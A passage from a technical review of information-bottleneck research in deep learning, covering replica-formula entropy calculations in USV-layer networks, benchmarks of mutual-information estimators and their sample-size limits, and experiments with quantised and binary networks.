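However, USV-layers are less flexible than ordinary layers. An ordinary layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² trainable weights, whereas a USV-layer has n. The main nonlinear network in the experiments has layers of 500, 1,000, 500, 250, 100 and 2 neurons, including the input layer. It would have 1,150,200 trainable weights with ordinary layers, but has 1,550 because every layer except the last is a USV-layer.

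To see how much such networks can still learn, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons on MNIST. The weights into the hidden layer were either random and fixed, fully trainable, or built from a stack of USV-layers with no activation functions in between. The weights out of the hidden layer were always trainable.

| Weights into the hidden layer | Trainable numbers in them | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
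|---|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 0 | 95.05% | 94.61% |
| 2 USV-layers | 1,000 | 97.80% | 96.10% |
| 3 USV-layers | 1,500 | 98.62% | 96.35% |
| 6 USV-layers | 3,000 | 99.93% | 96.54% |
| Ordinary | 392,000 | 100% | 98.18% |

Every stack of USV-layers beats random weights, so the layers clearly learn something. A stack of six almost matches the ordinary layer on the training set, but on the test set it closes only about half of the gap between random and ordinary weights. It also overfitted, with its test loss rising towards the end of training. So although USV-layers have few trainable numbers, they don't generalise better than ordinary ones.

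Other researchers have trained networks in a similar way for different reasons. In *Machine learning in spectral domain* (2020), training adjusts the eigenvalues of a network's weights while the eigenvectors stay fixed. Extra linear layers improved the results there too, and training a limited share of the eigenvectors along with the eigenvalues was enough to match conventional training on MNIST. *On the training of sparse and dense deep neural networks* (2021) extends the approach to singular values. These results suggest that training even a few of the directions makes a large difference, and USV-layers keep all of them fixed.

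### Compression in large ReLU and hardtanh networks

For their main test of the information bottleneck account, Gabrié and colleagues built a task with plenty of irrelevant information. They drew a code of 100 independent Gaussian numbers, multiplied it by a random matrix to get 500 correlated inputs, and added noise of variance 0.01 to each input. The label was the sign of the first number in the code. The other 99 numbers and the noise don't affect the label, so a network could discard them.

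The replica formula requires independent inputs, but these inputs are correlated. So they treated the random matrix that generates the data as an extra first layer, which lets the calculation start from the independent numbers in the code.

They trained two versions of the network with 1,550 weights, using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. One version used ReLU and the other used hardtanh, which replaces numbers below −1 with −1 and numbers above 1 with 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Both versions alternated linear layers with nonlinear ones, because the ReLU network did not train well without the linear layers. For the analysis only, they assumed Gaussian noise of variance 10⁻⁵ in the layer being measured, just before its activation function.

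Both networks learned the task. The ReLU network reached a best accuracy of 99.5% on the training set and 99.1% on the test set, and the hardtanh network reached 99.8% and 99.6%. I(X;T) fell during training in every hidden layer of both networks, though in some layers it first rose briefly. This rise was longer and larger in the hardtanh network. A second run with different random numbers showed the same pattern.

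The result contradicts the simple version of Saxe and colleagues' finding, that networks compress if their activation function flattens at both ends and not otherwise. An estimator that fails in wide layers can't explain the result, because the values were calculated from a formula rather than estimated from samples. The formula is conjectured, but if it holds, the values are correct for the assumed noise.

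Other results fit the account less well. Compression had been stronger in deeper layers in the 2017 experiment, but it was not here. In the hardtanh network, two layers went through an initial phase without compression. If compression made networks generalise, test accuracy should have lagged behind training accuracy during this phase, but it did not. Gabrié and colleagues concluded that the link between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

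However, the experiment was a weak test of that link. At their usual few hundred examples per input, a network with 1,550 weights would have had more than 100,000 examples, so it would be unlikely to overfit whether or not it compressed. A better test would use so few examples that some networks overfit, then check whether those networks compress less.

### Changing the initial weights

In another experiment, Gabrié and colleagues used almost the same classification task, with hardtanh in all four hidden layers, and varied only the size of the initial weights. For a layer with n inputs, the variance of the weights was 4/n, 1/n or 1/(4n). In one network information only fell during training, in another it only rose, and in the third it did both.

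They were surprised that information rose at all with the largest weights, since hardtanh should lose information as it saturates. This may be because the neurons were saturated from the start. In untrained hardtanh networks, where the formula is better justified, information first rises and then falls as the weights grow. A network that starts beyond the peak can gain information if training makes its neurons less saturated.

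Gabrié and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the final performance of the three networks as identical. The best test accuracies were 99.4%, 99.4% and 97.4%, so the network with the smallest initial weights made about four times as many errors as the others. But the first two networks performed equally well despite having different information curves. This is good evidence that, at least in USV networks, the shape of the information curve does not determine how well a network generalises. They write that "a simple information theory of deep learning remains out-of-reach".

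They also trained a network on a regression task with uncorrelated inputs, using two ReLU layers of 2,500 and 1,000 neurons with five USV-layers before each activation function. Information fell in every layer, apart from a slight early rise in the first, and this time it fell a little more in the deeper layers. These networks can therefore compress without correlated inputs. Their linear students, also trained on uncorrelated inputs, had gained information throughout.

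### What the assumed noise does to these results

A formula for the entropy removes the need to estimate it, but researchers still have to choose the noise. Gabrié and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is "somewhat arbitrary". They trained and tested the networks without noise, so the objections of Saxe and colleagues still apply.

The first hidden layer shows this most clearly. It is linear in both versions of the main network, and its inputs are Gaussian, so the log-determinant formula gives its information exactly. With noise of variance 10⁻⁵, the signal in every direction is far stronger than the noise at the usual size of the initial weights. In that case the formula reduces to

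I(X;T) ≈ constant + log₂ s₁ + log₂ s₂ + … + log₂ s₅₀₀,

where the s's are the layer's 500 singular values. If training shrinks each of them by a tenth, I(X;T) drops by about 76 bits. Yet the layer has discarded nothing, because the next layer could undo the change by multiplying by 10/9. As long as the signal stays well above the noise, compression in this layer just means that its singular values have shrunk on average.

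USV-layers are also poor at the kind of compression the account describes. An ordinary layer can drop any direction of its input and keep the rest. A USV-layer first applies the random rotation V, which spreads every direction of the input over all the numbers that S then rescales. To remove one direction completely, such as one of the 99 irrelevant numbers in the code, it would have to set all its singular values to zero. Several layers with activation functions in between have more ways to separate relevant from irrelevant information, but these networks may still compress less selectively than ordinary ones, and so gain less from compressing.

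The hardtanh results don't show what the same analysis would find in a tanh network. Gabrié and colleagues used hardtanh as a stand-in for tanh because its integrals are quicker to calculate, but they assumed that the noise enters before the activation function, where the two functions differ in whether they remove information. Tanh is reversible, so applying it after the noise removes no information, however saturated the neuron is. Hardtanh does remove information, because it turns every number above 1 into exactly 1. A tanh layer measured in this way would therefore show no loss from its own saturation, only from changes in its weights or in earlier layers.

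### How far these networks resemble ordinary ones

Frozen random directions matter because the information in a deep network depends on how the directions of its layers align. Take two linear layers that each have singular values 3 and 1/3, with white inputs and noise of variance 1. If the strong output direction of the first layer feeds the strong input direction of the second, the combined singular values are 9 and 1/9, and the second layer carries 3.19 bits. If it feeds the weak direction instead, both combined values are 1, and the second layer carries 1 bit. The replica formula would give the same answer for both networks, because it uses only the singular values of each layer and assumes that the directions are unrelated. Its answer could therefore be far off for an ordinary network whose layers have aligned.

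Layers do align in deep linear networks. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018) bounds the overlap between the strongest output direction of one layer and the strongest input direction of the next. This overlap approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as the weights grow.

Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, found the same in ordinary ReLU networks. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Lee used AdamW, a common version of gradient descent, to train 512 networks with hidden layers of 256 neurons and random orthogonal starting weights. The average overlap between neighbouring layers rose from about 0.05, the value for unrelated directions, to nearly 1 after 50,000 steps. In another 512 networks, trained with random noise added to every step, the layers lined up only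 partly, and one pair of layers did not line up at all.

Lee explains the alignment through weight decay. Two adjacent layers each have a pattern of strengths across the neurons they share. Weight decay steadily shrinks the difference between these patterns, until the directions one layer sends most strongly are those the next layer receives most strongly. ReLU counteracts this when different examples activate different neurons. The derivation applies to the networks trained with noise, but not directly to those trained with AdamW.

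The weights of the networks in Lee's study also became concentrated in a few directions. The stable rank of a layer, which is roughly the number of directions that share its weight, fell from 256 to about 6 or 7 in most layers within 4,000 steps. A USV-layer could reach a similarly low stable rank by shrinking most of its singular values, but the constraint that makes its entropy calculable would prevent it from ever lining up with its neighbour, as layers do in ordinary training.

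It is less certain how common strong alignment is in larger networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a different pattern from Lee's, in which a small amount of alignment appears between the strongest directions of neighbouring layers soon after training begins and then becomes more diffuse. If this is typical, large networks may come closer to the formula's assumptions than small ones trained for a long time with weight decay. But weak alignment between the strongest directions does not make whole matrices independent, so nobody can safely apply the formula to an ordinary trained network just by plugging in its singular values.

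Gabrié and colleagues' networks also differ from ordinary ones in smaller ways. They have no biases (the constants that ordinary neurons add to their summed inputs) because the formula did not yet allow for them. The data are synthetic because the calculation needs a known random process that generates the inputs. The MNIST experiment measured only accuracy, not information.

### Calculations for fully trained networks

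Gabrié and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the replica method could describe how a network learns its weights. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues took up that question for wide nonlinear networks in which every weight is trainable.

The teacher in their set-up is a nonlinear network with random weights, and the student has the same architecture. Layer widths grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. The student is ideal, meaning it draws its weights from the exact distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data. The theory gives the lowest error that any method could achieve.

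The theory predicts an abrupt change in what the student learns as the number of examples grows. With few examples, the student learns only a simple approximation to the teacher. Beyond a threshold, its individual neurons begin to match the teacher's, first in the layers nearest the input and later in deeper ones. For some teachers, the training algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tried got stuck before reaching this better solution. The theory covers many activation functions for networks with one hidden layer, but for three or more hidden layers it requires functions with no linear or quadratic part, which excludes the standard ones.

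This work removes the frozen directions of USV-layers, but it does not yet test the information bottleneck account. The mutual information in the theory is between the teacher's weights and the training data, not between an input and a layer. This quantity is closer to the memorisation term in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. Because the ideal student's weights have the same statistical relationship to the data as the teacher's, the theory also gives how much information the student's weights carry about its training set. Barbier and colleagues' theory describes only the outcome of learning, not how it proceeds, so their results don't bear on whether a compression phase occurs. To find out, someone would have to calculate I(X;T) for such a network at successive stages of training.

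## How far agreement on linear cases supports estimates for nonlinear networks

The replica formula gives the entropy of a wide random network without samples, so researchers can use it to check sample-based estimators. Gabrié and colleagues did this for untrained networks with two layers of 1,000 neurons, a case for which their theorem guarantees the formula in the limit of large width. They compared linear, hardtanh and ReLU networks to show whether an estimator that works on a linear network also works on nonlinear ones of the same size.

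The inputs were independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the weights were Gaussian with standard deviation g/√1,000, where g ranged from 0.1 to 10, around the value usually recommended at the start of training. The analysis assumed noise of variance 10⁻⁵ just before each activation function, and each estimator used 1,000 samples of a layer's activations. Drawing new samples barely changed the estimates.

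### Two estimators on three kinds of network

One estimator came from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, and uses the distances between neighbouring samples. Let r be the distance from a sample to its nearest neighbour. With N samples, the ball of radius r around the sample should hold roughly 1/N of the probability. The ball's volume is c·rᵈ, where d is the number of neurons and c is a constant, so the density near the sample is roughly 1/(N·c·rᵈ). Averaging the negative logarithm of the density over all the samples gives, in nats,

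h(T) ≈ d × (average of log r) + log N + log c + 0.58,

where the last term corrects for the randomness of the distances.

The other estimator, from Kolchinsky and colleagues, centers a Gaussian on each sample and fits the width of the Gaussians to the data. It then uses the distances between samples to calculate an upper bound on the entropy of the mixture.

In the linear network, both estimates rose with g much as the exact entropy did, but they were too high. The nearest-neighbour formula assumes the density is even throughout each ball, and Kraskov and colleagues identify unevenness as the main source of its bias. In 1,000 dimensions, the assumption is far from true. For 1,000 independent neurons with variance 1, a sample's nearest neighbour among 1,000 samples is about 42 units away, although every sample is only about 32 units from the centre of the distribution. The formula gives about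 1,700 nats, while the true entropy is 1,419.

A constant overestimate would do little harm, since research on compression is about rises and falls. But the correct slope is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the estimator would give the same slope whatever the shape of the distribution. Doubling g doubles nearly every activation in the first layer, so it doubles every distance r, and the formula adds d log 2, which is 1,000 bits for 1,000 neurons. The true entropy of a linear layer also rises by 1,000 bits.

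The ReLU network exposed this. Both estimators still rose as steeply as they would for a linear network with the same weights, while the replica formula gave half that slope. A single neuron is enough to see why half is right. Its summed input is equally likely to be positive or negative. When it is negative, the output is exactly zero, whatever the size of the weights. When it is positive, doubling the weights doubles the output, which adds one bit of entropy. On average, doubling the weights therefore adds half a bit per neuron, or 500 bits for the layer. (The outputs that pile up at zero have no density, so the entropy has to combine a discrete part, for whether the neuron is on, with a continuous part, for its value when it is.)

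The estimators treated all 1,000 neurons as continuous, although only about 500 vary continuously around any one sample and the rest stay at zero. Handling the zeros more carefully would not have helped much, because there are 2^1,000 possible on/off patterns. Practically every one of the 1,000 samples therefore has its own pattern and no neighbour on the same piece of the distribution.

Getting the slope wrong can reverse a conclusion about compression. Suppose training makes the weights of a ReLU layer 10% larger, which adds about 69 bits of entropy, and also changes the layer in another way that removes 100 bits. The entropy falls by 31 bits. An estimator with the linear slope adds 138 bits for the larger weights, so it reports a rise of 38 bits even if it measures the other change perfectly.

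The estimators did better on the hardtanh network. As g grew, the entropy rose to a peak and then fell, and both estimates rose and fell with it, though they were again too high. Success on the linear network therefore carried over to only one of the two nonlinear activation functions, and an analyst could not have predicted which one from the linear results.

### Training and nonlinearity together

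Gabrié and colleagues also tested whether their own formula stays accurate during training, since its proofs assume random weights. They trained linear student networks with three USV-layers, in which only the singular values can change, followed by one ordinary layer. The widths ranged from 100 to 1,500, with five runs at each. Throughout training, they compared the formula's value for I(X;T) with the exact one. The errors tended to grow with depth, but they were very small and shrank sharply as the layers got wider.

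In the linear students, any correlation between the singular values of different layers was therefore too weak to matter. But they had no exact answer to compare with for the nonlinear networks, which they most wanted to study, and wrote "we assume that is also the case for non-linear networks". In their conclusion, they list further confirmation of the formula after training as future work.

| | Random weights, before training | USV-layers, after training |
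|---|---|---|
| Linear network | Exact formula, which the replica formula matches | Exact formula, which the replica formula closely matches in simulations |
| Nonlinear network | Theorem for wide networks with Gaussian weights | No theorem and no exact answer |

All of their findings about compression in large ReLU and hardtanh networks belong in the bottom right cell, for networks that are both trained and nonlinear. The case for trusting the formula there is an argument by analogy. Since training doesn't make the formula less accurate in linear networks, and nonlinearity doesn't make it less accurate in untrained ones, the two together shouldn't either. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it fails if training and nonlinearity interact.

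ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer of them has a positive average. If 1,000 ReLU neurons each receive a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, each has an average output of about 0.4. With random weights of the usual size, these averages shift the input to each neuron in the next layer up or down by a constant amount, typically about 0.4. The part of that input that varies between examples has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the shift strongly affects how often the neuron is on, and therefore the layer's entropy.

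Training could strengthen or weaken these pushes by changing the particular singular values that act most on the average. The replica formula would miss this because it uses only the overall distribution of singular values. The linear check would miss it too, because a linear network whose inputs average zero has no constant push to change. The effect may be negligible in practice, but a direct check is hard to design because the formula is accurate only for wide layers and samples give reliable estimates only for narrow ones.

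### What a linear test can reveal

Linear tests are much better at ruling out estimators than at showing that they are reliable. If an estimator fails when every variable is Gaussian, there is little reason to trust it in a more complicated case with the same width, noise level and sample size. Comparing estimates with the exact formula will also expose mistakes such as a missing factor of ½ or the wrong input variance. The comparison can also show that a substitute for mutual information measures something else. For example, Spiridonov and colleagues found in their linear test that a layer can be easier to reconstruct yet carry less information.

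A linear test cannot reveal a fault that matters only when the variables are not Gaussian. An extreme example is an estimator that measures correlations and puts them into the Gaussian formula. Suppose X is Gaussian with variance 1 and T is X plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mutual information is 6.6 bits, and the estimator gives the correct value. If T is instead the absolute value of X plus the same noise, which two ReLU neurons and a sum can produce, it still gives the size of X very precisely but not its sign, so the mutual information is about 5.6 bits. The estimator misses all of it, because X and its absolute value have a correlation of zero and so its estimate is zero.

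An estimator that does not assume Gaussian variables can have a milder form of the same problem. Nonlinear layers produce outputs that concentrate at zero, form tight clusters or lie on curved sheets, none of which happens in a linear layer with Gaussian inputs.

### Bending Gaussian variables

Estimators can also be tested on harder cases with exact answers. A suitable reversible map leaves mutual information unchanged, which let Butakov and colleagues shrink images before measuring it. For the same reason, one can start with Gaussian variables, whose mutual information has a simple formula, and map them to a more complicated distribution without changing the answer.

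Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, proved a general version. If f and g are continuous and never send two different points to the same place, then

I(f(X);g(Y)) = I(X;Y).

The maps f and g may even add dimensions, for example by rolling a line into a spiral in the plane. To build a test, one draws pairs (x, y) from a distribution with a known answer and gives the estimator the pairs (f(x), g(y)) instead.

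Czyż and colleagues made 40 such tasks, starting from Gaussian distributions and from Student distributions, which have longer tails. Each variable had between 1 and 25 dimensions, and most comparisons used 10,000 samples. They concluded that the usual practice of testing on Gaussian variables gives a "biased and overly optimistic view of estimator performance".

An estimator can pass one linear-Gaussian test and fail another. KSG, the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues for estimating mutual information directly, was accurate when every dimension of one Gaussian variable was correlated with every dimension of the other. In a second test, only two pairs of dimensions were correlated, each with a correlation of 0.8, and the rest were noise. The true mutual information was about 1 nat. KSG's estimate was about 70% of this value with 5 dimensions on each side, but only 10% with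 25, because distances in 25 dimensions depend mostly on the noise. The second test resembles the case that the bottleneck account is about, a layer in which only a few directions matter.

Neural estimators were more accurate on these sparse tasks. They train a network to distinguish true pairs (x, y) from pairs matched at random, and derive the mutual information from how well it does so. But applying nonlinear maps to the variables also reduced their accuracy. One map rotates each point x around the origin by an angle proportional to the square of its distance from the origin, which winds the distribution into a spiral. With three dimensions on each side, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian variables, but only up to about 2 nats after the spiral map, although the map does not change the true mutual information.

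The method that assumes Gaussian variables did best on Gaussian tasks and needed the fewest samples. It still worked when the variables were mildly distorted, but it failed on the spiral and on Student variables, which can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other because they tend to take extreme values together. An analyst who chose an estimator by its results on Gaussian variables would therefore have chosen one that fails in these other cases.

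The theorem also provides an exact test that looks more like part of a neural network. A linear layer receives Gaussian inputs, and each neuron adds Gaussian noise and then applies tanh. Because tanh is invertible, the log-determinant formula still gives the mutual information exactly. The mutual information rises as the weights grow, even when nearly all the activations are close to −1 or 1, so an estimate that shows compression here is wrong.

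The formula applies to only one layer, because a second layer would mix the tanh outputs and its summed inputs would not be Gaussian. It also doesn't apply to ReLU or hardtanh, which are not reversible. Czyż and colleagues acknowledge that transforming variables one at a time cannot produce every joint distribution. The more serious limit for research on compression is that reversible maps never discard information, and the dispute is about whether layers do.

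### Synthetic images

For their tests, Butakov and colleagues drew pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with a chosen mutual information and used smooth maps to turn each variable into an image. The images showed either a blurry spot, determined by two numbers, or a rectangle, determined by four. They had 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels, and each experiment used 5,000 samples.

Four classical estimators, based on kernel densities or nearest neighbours, failed completely on the raw pixels. After an autoencoder had compressed the images, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator did best and tracked the true values well, while other methods tended to overestimate or underestimate them. This is much better evidence than a test on raw Gaussian variables, because the test involved hundreds of pixels and a complicated map.

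The test images satisfy the method's main assumption by design, since two or four numbers completely determine each picture. The tests therefore show that the method works if the assumption holds, but they cannot show that the assumption holds for handwritten digits or for the layers of a trained classifier.

### A broader comparison in 2026

In July 2026, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, published the widest comparison so far. (Butakov is one of its authors.) They tested three families of estimator:

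- KSG and WKL use distances between neighbouring samples. WKL is the weighted method that had done best on the synthetic images.
- MINE and InfoNCE train a network to tell true pairs from random ones.
- MINDE trains diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. MINDE-C compares a model of X alone with a model of X given Y, and MINDE-J models both variables together.

In the largest tests, each variable consisted of 64 independent parts, and each part shared 2 nats of information with its counterpart in the other variable, so the true mutual information was 128 nats. The estimators used 100,000 samples. The table gives averages over 10 runs, in nats.

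| Estimator | Gaussian | Uniform | Log-gamma and exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 5.0 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| WKL | 60.7 | 10.1 | 138.1 |
| InfoNCE | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| MINE | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| MINDE-C | 99.6 | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| MINDE-J | 103.1 | 30.9 | 287.5 |

The comparison between the first two columns is the most useful for neural networks. To get the uniform variables, Foresti and colleagues passed each Gaussian number through an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends, much like tanh. The function is reversible and acts on one number at a time, so it leaves the dependence between the variables unchanged. Yet applying this one function cut MINDE-C's estimate from 78% of the true information to 39%, and MINDE-J's from 81% to 24%.

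The last column is stronger evidence against using a linear test to choose an estimator. MINDE-J, the most accurate method on Gaussian variables, gave an estimate here that was more than twice the true value. WKL came closest, but its estimates varied so much between runs that this may be luck.

The ranking changed again under other conditions. With 4 parts and a true value of 8 nats, MINDE-C was very accurate on Gaussian variables given 100,000 samples, with an estimate of 7.8 nats. Its estimate rose to 28.9 nats with 1,000 samples and to 360 with 100. KSG's estimate from 100 samples was 3.4 nats, which is also wrong but much closer to the true value. KSG and WKL were also the most accurate family in low dimensions and needed the least computation.

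They also tested real images, controlling the mutual information by pairing images that shared a label or had related levels of brightness. For the label tests on CIFAR-10, they first trained a network to reduce each photograph to a short list of numbers. With 16 numbers per image, KSG was almost perfect, with errors of at most 0.01 nats. WKL's error equaled the true value every time, as it would if WKL always reported zero. Butakov and colleagues had selected WKL because of its results on synthetic images, so a good result on one nonlinear benchmark does not guarantee a good result on the next.

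Foresti and colleagues found that the correlated Gaussian was the easiest distribution in their tests of sample size and dimension, and that there was "no universal winner". Compressing the data first helped, even for neural estimators. This supports the general strategy of Butakov and colleagues, but not their choice of estimator.

### How much information a sample can show

Even in the linear case, some estimators have no chance of finding the right value. Take a linear layer of 1,000 neurons with white inputs, and let all its singular values be 1. With noise of variance 10⁻⁵, the log-determinant formula gives

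I(X;T) = 1,000 × ½ log₂(1 + 100,000) ≈ 8,300 bits.

An estimator that cannot exceed log N gives at most 10 bits from N = 1,000 samples. If training removed half of the directions, the layer would lose about 4,150 bits, and the estimate would still be about 10 bits.

| Estimator | Highest possible value | With 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Counting occupied bins | log N | 10.0 bits |
| Distances between activations, with a fixed noise level | log N | 10.0 bits |
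| Entropy of a table of similarities | log N | 10.0 bits |
| InfoNCE | log of the batch size | at most 10.0 bits |
| KSG | about log N + 0.58 nats | 10.8 bits |

These limits apply to the estimates that Saxe and colleagues made with a fixed noise level and to the similarity tables of Wickstrøm and colleagues. InfoNCE trains a network to pick out the true partner of x from a batch of K candidates, so its estimate cannot exceed log K. Its value in all three columns of the earlier table is 6.24 nats, the natural logarithm of 512, so the batches presumably held 512 pairs.

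The entropy estimators in Gabrié and colleagues' comparison have no such limit. They estimate a density from distances and multiply by the number of dimensions, so they could get near the right answer with 1,000 samples but could also overshoot it. WKL, MINE and MINDE have no fixed limit either.

Analysts can make the true value low enough to estimate by assuming more noise. For this layer, reducing it from 8,300 bits to 10 would require a noise variance of about 72, compared with a signal variance of 1 in each neuron. The estimate would then describe a layer in which noise obscures almost all of the signal.

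Better algorithms cannot simply remove the limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that turns N samples into a guaranteed lower bound, meaning a number that is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. They proved that if N is at least 50, such a method will, with probability at least 96%, report no more than

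2 ln N + 5 nats.

For 1,000 samples, this is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. To certify 8,300 bits, one would need about 10 to the power 1,249 samples.

The proof relies on the fact that very different distributions can produce samples that look alike. Suppose 1,000 samples are all different. They might come from a variable with infinitely many values. But a variable with 68 million equally likely values would also give 1,000 different samples more than 99% of the time, and its entropy is only 26 bits. A method that must be right in both cases cannot give an estimate much above 26 bits in either. A variable's mutual information with anything else is at most its entropy, so the same limit applies to mutual information. The limit also holds for continuous variables, because fine enough bins approximate their mutual information as closely as desired.

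The theorem applies only to estimators that give a lower bound, guarantee that bound, and do so for every distribution. An estimator that gives up any of these conditions can report larger values. McAllester and Stratos suggested an estimator that fits one model to X alone and another to X given Y, measures how well each predicts the data, and subtracts. Each measurement is an upper bound on an entropy, and it can be accurate with a modest number of samples even if the entropy is large. But the difference between the two is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

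McAllester and Stratos tested their new method on 128 pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats. The estimators trained for 3,000 steps, with 128 new samples at each step. The new method estimated 104.2 nats, MINE gave 34.6, and a method equivalent to InfoNCE gave 4.85, which is the logarithm of 128. McAllester and Stratos chose the settings for all of the methods using the true answer, which is not available in real research.

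The new method did equally well when its Gaussian distribution was replaced with a logistic one, which has a similar bell shape, so its model does not have to be exactly right. But the variables in this test were still Gaussian. Estimators rely on assumptions about the distribution to get past the sample limit, and the assumption that variables are smooth and bell-shaped is certain to hold only in a linear test.

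The diffusion models behind MINDE also depend on smoothness. Foresti and colleagues derived a bound on the error of MINDE-C that grows slowly with the total mutual information, but only if the information in each dimension stays moderate. As the information per dimension increases, the values of X that are compatible with a given Y lie in a very narrow region, which is hard for a network to learn. They also point out that MINDE is never trained on clean data, so it misses information that even slight noise would destroy.

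Small assumed noise creates this difficulty. With a variance of 10⁻⁵, each neuron in the 1,000-neuron example carries 5.8 nats, and the input determines its activation to within about 0.003. Rounding error also starts to matter. Foresti and colleagues calculated that for a pair of Gaussian numbers, an error of one millionth in the correlation, about the precision of standard computer arithmetic, becomes serious at around 6.6 nats. At 5.8 nats, the same error changes the result by about 0.1 nats. If the errors in all 1,000 neurons had the same sign, the total would be off by about 100 nats, even for an estimator that correctly assumed a linear network with Gaussian inputs.

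## What networks with discrete activations show

Researchers can train networks in which I(X;T) is finite instead of improving the estimator. If each of a layer's d neurons can take only m values, the layer has at most mᵈ states, and its entropy is at most d log m. Because the input determines the state, I(X;T) equals H(T). Researchers don't have to assume bins or noise, and any loss of information is real. If the network itself rounds two slightly different activations to the same level, no later layer can recover the difference.

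### Rounding activations during training

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained "quantised" networks, which round their activations. Engineers developed these networks to save memory and time on devices such as phones. In each epoch, the training algorithm records the smallest and largest activation in each layer. It rounds every activation to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced values between them, where k is the number of bits, and passes the rounded value to the next layer. It ignores the rounding only when calculating gradients.

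Lorenzen and colleagues concede that they have only moved where the rounding happens. But this answers two of the objections to binning. An analyst can no longer change the result by choosing different bin edges, because the levels are part of the network. Enlarging one neuron's activations and shrinking its outgoing weights can now change the network's output, because it widens the gaps between levels for the whole layer.

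Their main experiments used 8 bits, or 256 levels. They trained the 2017 network on its original task for 8,000 epochs, with either tanh or ReLU in the hidden layers, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They also trained several ReLU networks on MNIST, 20 times each.

| 8-bit network | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 2017 task | Only the last one clearly compressed | Compressed |
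| ReLU, 2017 task | Little or no compression | Compressed |
| ReLU, MNIST, layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons | Slight compression around epoch 1,500 | Compressed |
| ReLU, MNIST, four layers of 10 neurons | Information stayed near its maximum | Compressed |

In the tanh network, the last hidden layer has three neurons and about 17 million possible states, far more than the 4,096 input patterns. The layer could have given every pattern its own state but still merged some of them, probably because tanh pushed many activations into the top and bottom levels.

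Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the 2017 results were not an artefact of binning, and that Saxe and colleagues were right that some networks do not compress. The first conclusion is fair for the last hidden layer but too generous for the earlier ones. The 2017 experiment found compression throughout the network, whereas at 8 bits the earlier hidden layers kept nearly all their information during training.

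How much information a network loses also depends on its precision. With 4 bits, or 16 levels, several more layers of the tanh network lost information, and the information plane looked much like the original one. With 32 bits, almost no information disappeared between layers. The number of bits therefore matters as much as the bin width did, although changing it changes the network and not just the measurement. Accuracy varied much less. The 8-bit networks did about as well as ordinary ones, and the 4-bit networks did only slightly worse. A tanh network evidently doesn't need to lose much information to do well on this task.

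The MNIST results support the same conclusion. The network that narrowed to two neurons compressed a little and reached about 90% accuracy, while the one with four layers of 10 neurons barely compressed and reached about 95%. The narrow layer probably caused both the compression and the lower accuracy.

An appendix to *Information Bottleneck* describes a control in which the networks spent 1,000 epochs before normal training learning shuffled labels, from which they could learn nothing about the real ones. I(X;T) rose, and so did I(T;Y), the hidden layers' information about the real labels, especially with ReLU. A layer that distinguishes more inputs also carries more information about anything those inputs determine, so a rise in a hidden layer's I(T;Y) does not by itself show that the network is learning the task.

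### Neurons with two states

Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose weights and activations were all −1 or +1, the coarsest possible rounding. They found no separate compression phase. On MNIST, the layers lost information about the input from the start, while they were still learning the labels. The gradients did not switch from drift to diffusion either, which is evidence against the 2017 explanation of compression.

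The MNIST network had layers of 20 neurons, so each layer had about a million possible states. Nothnagel and Geiger object that this is too many to measure with 60,000 images. They are right about the measured values, but the direction of the change is more reliable, because too few samples make a large entropy look smaller than it is. If the layers really did end with few states in use, the true fall in entropy was at least as big as the measured one.

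Random binary neurons behave differently. Geiger describes an experiment by Nguyen and Choi in which each neuron switched on with a probability that depended on its input. Information about the input rose throughout training on the 2017 task, and no compression phase appeared even when the training objective rewarded compression.

### An exact benchmark for counting states

The obvious way to estimate H(T) in a binary network is to count how often each state occurs in a sample, a method known as the plug-in estimator. The coin-flip test by Nothnagel and Geiger shows when it can be trusted. They used strings of D independent binary variables, each equal to 1 with probability p, so the true entropy is

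H = −D (p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)).

With 1,000 samples, the estimates fell below the true entropy from about 7 or 8 variables onwards, whether p was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They levelled off towards a ceiling of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, while the true entropy kept growing linearly.

An entropy estimate can be wrong without reaching its ceiling of log₂ N. With p = 0.9, the true entropy of 20 variables is 9.4 bits, which is below the ceiling, but the estimate was still too low.

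The shortfall arises because chance makes some states more common in the sample than others, and the estimator treats this unevenness as real. A standard approximation, which Wu and Yang (2014) quote in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, puts the average shortfall at

(S − 1)/(2N) nats,

where S is the number of possible states. With 1,000 samples it is about 0.02 bits for 5 variables, 0.09 bits for 7 and 0.37 bits for 9, roughly doubling with each extra variable. The approximation breaks down once the states outnumber the samples.

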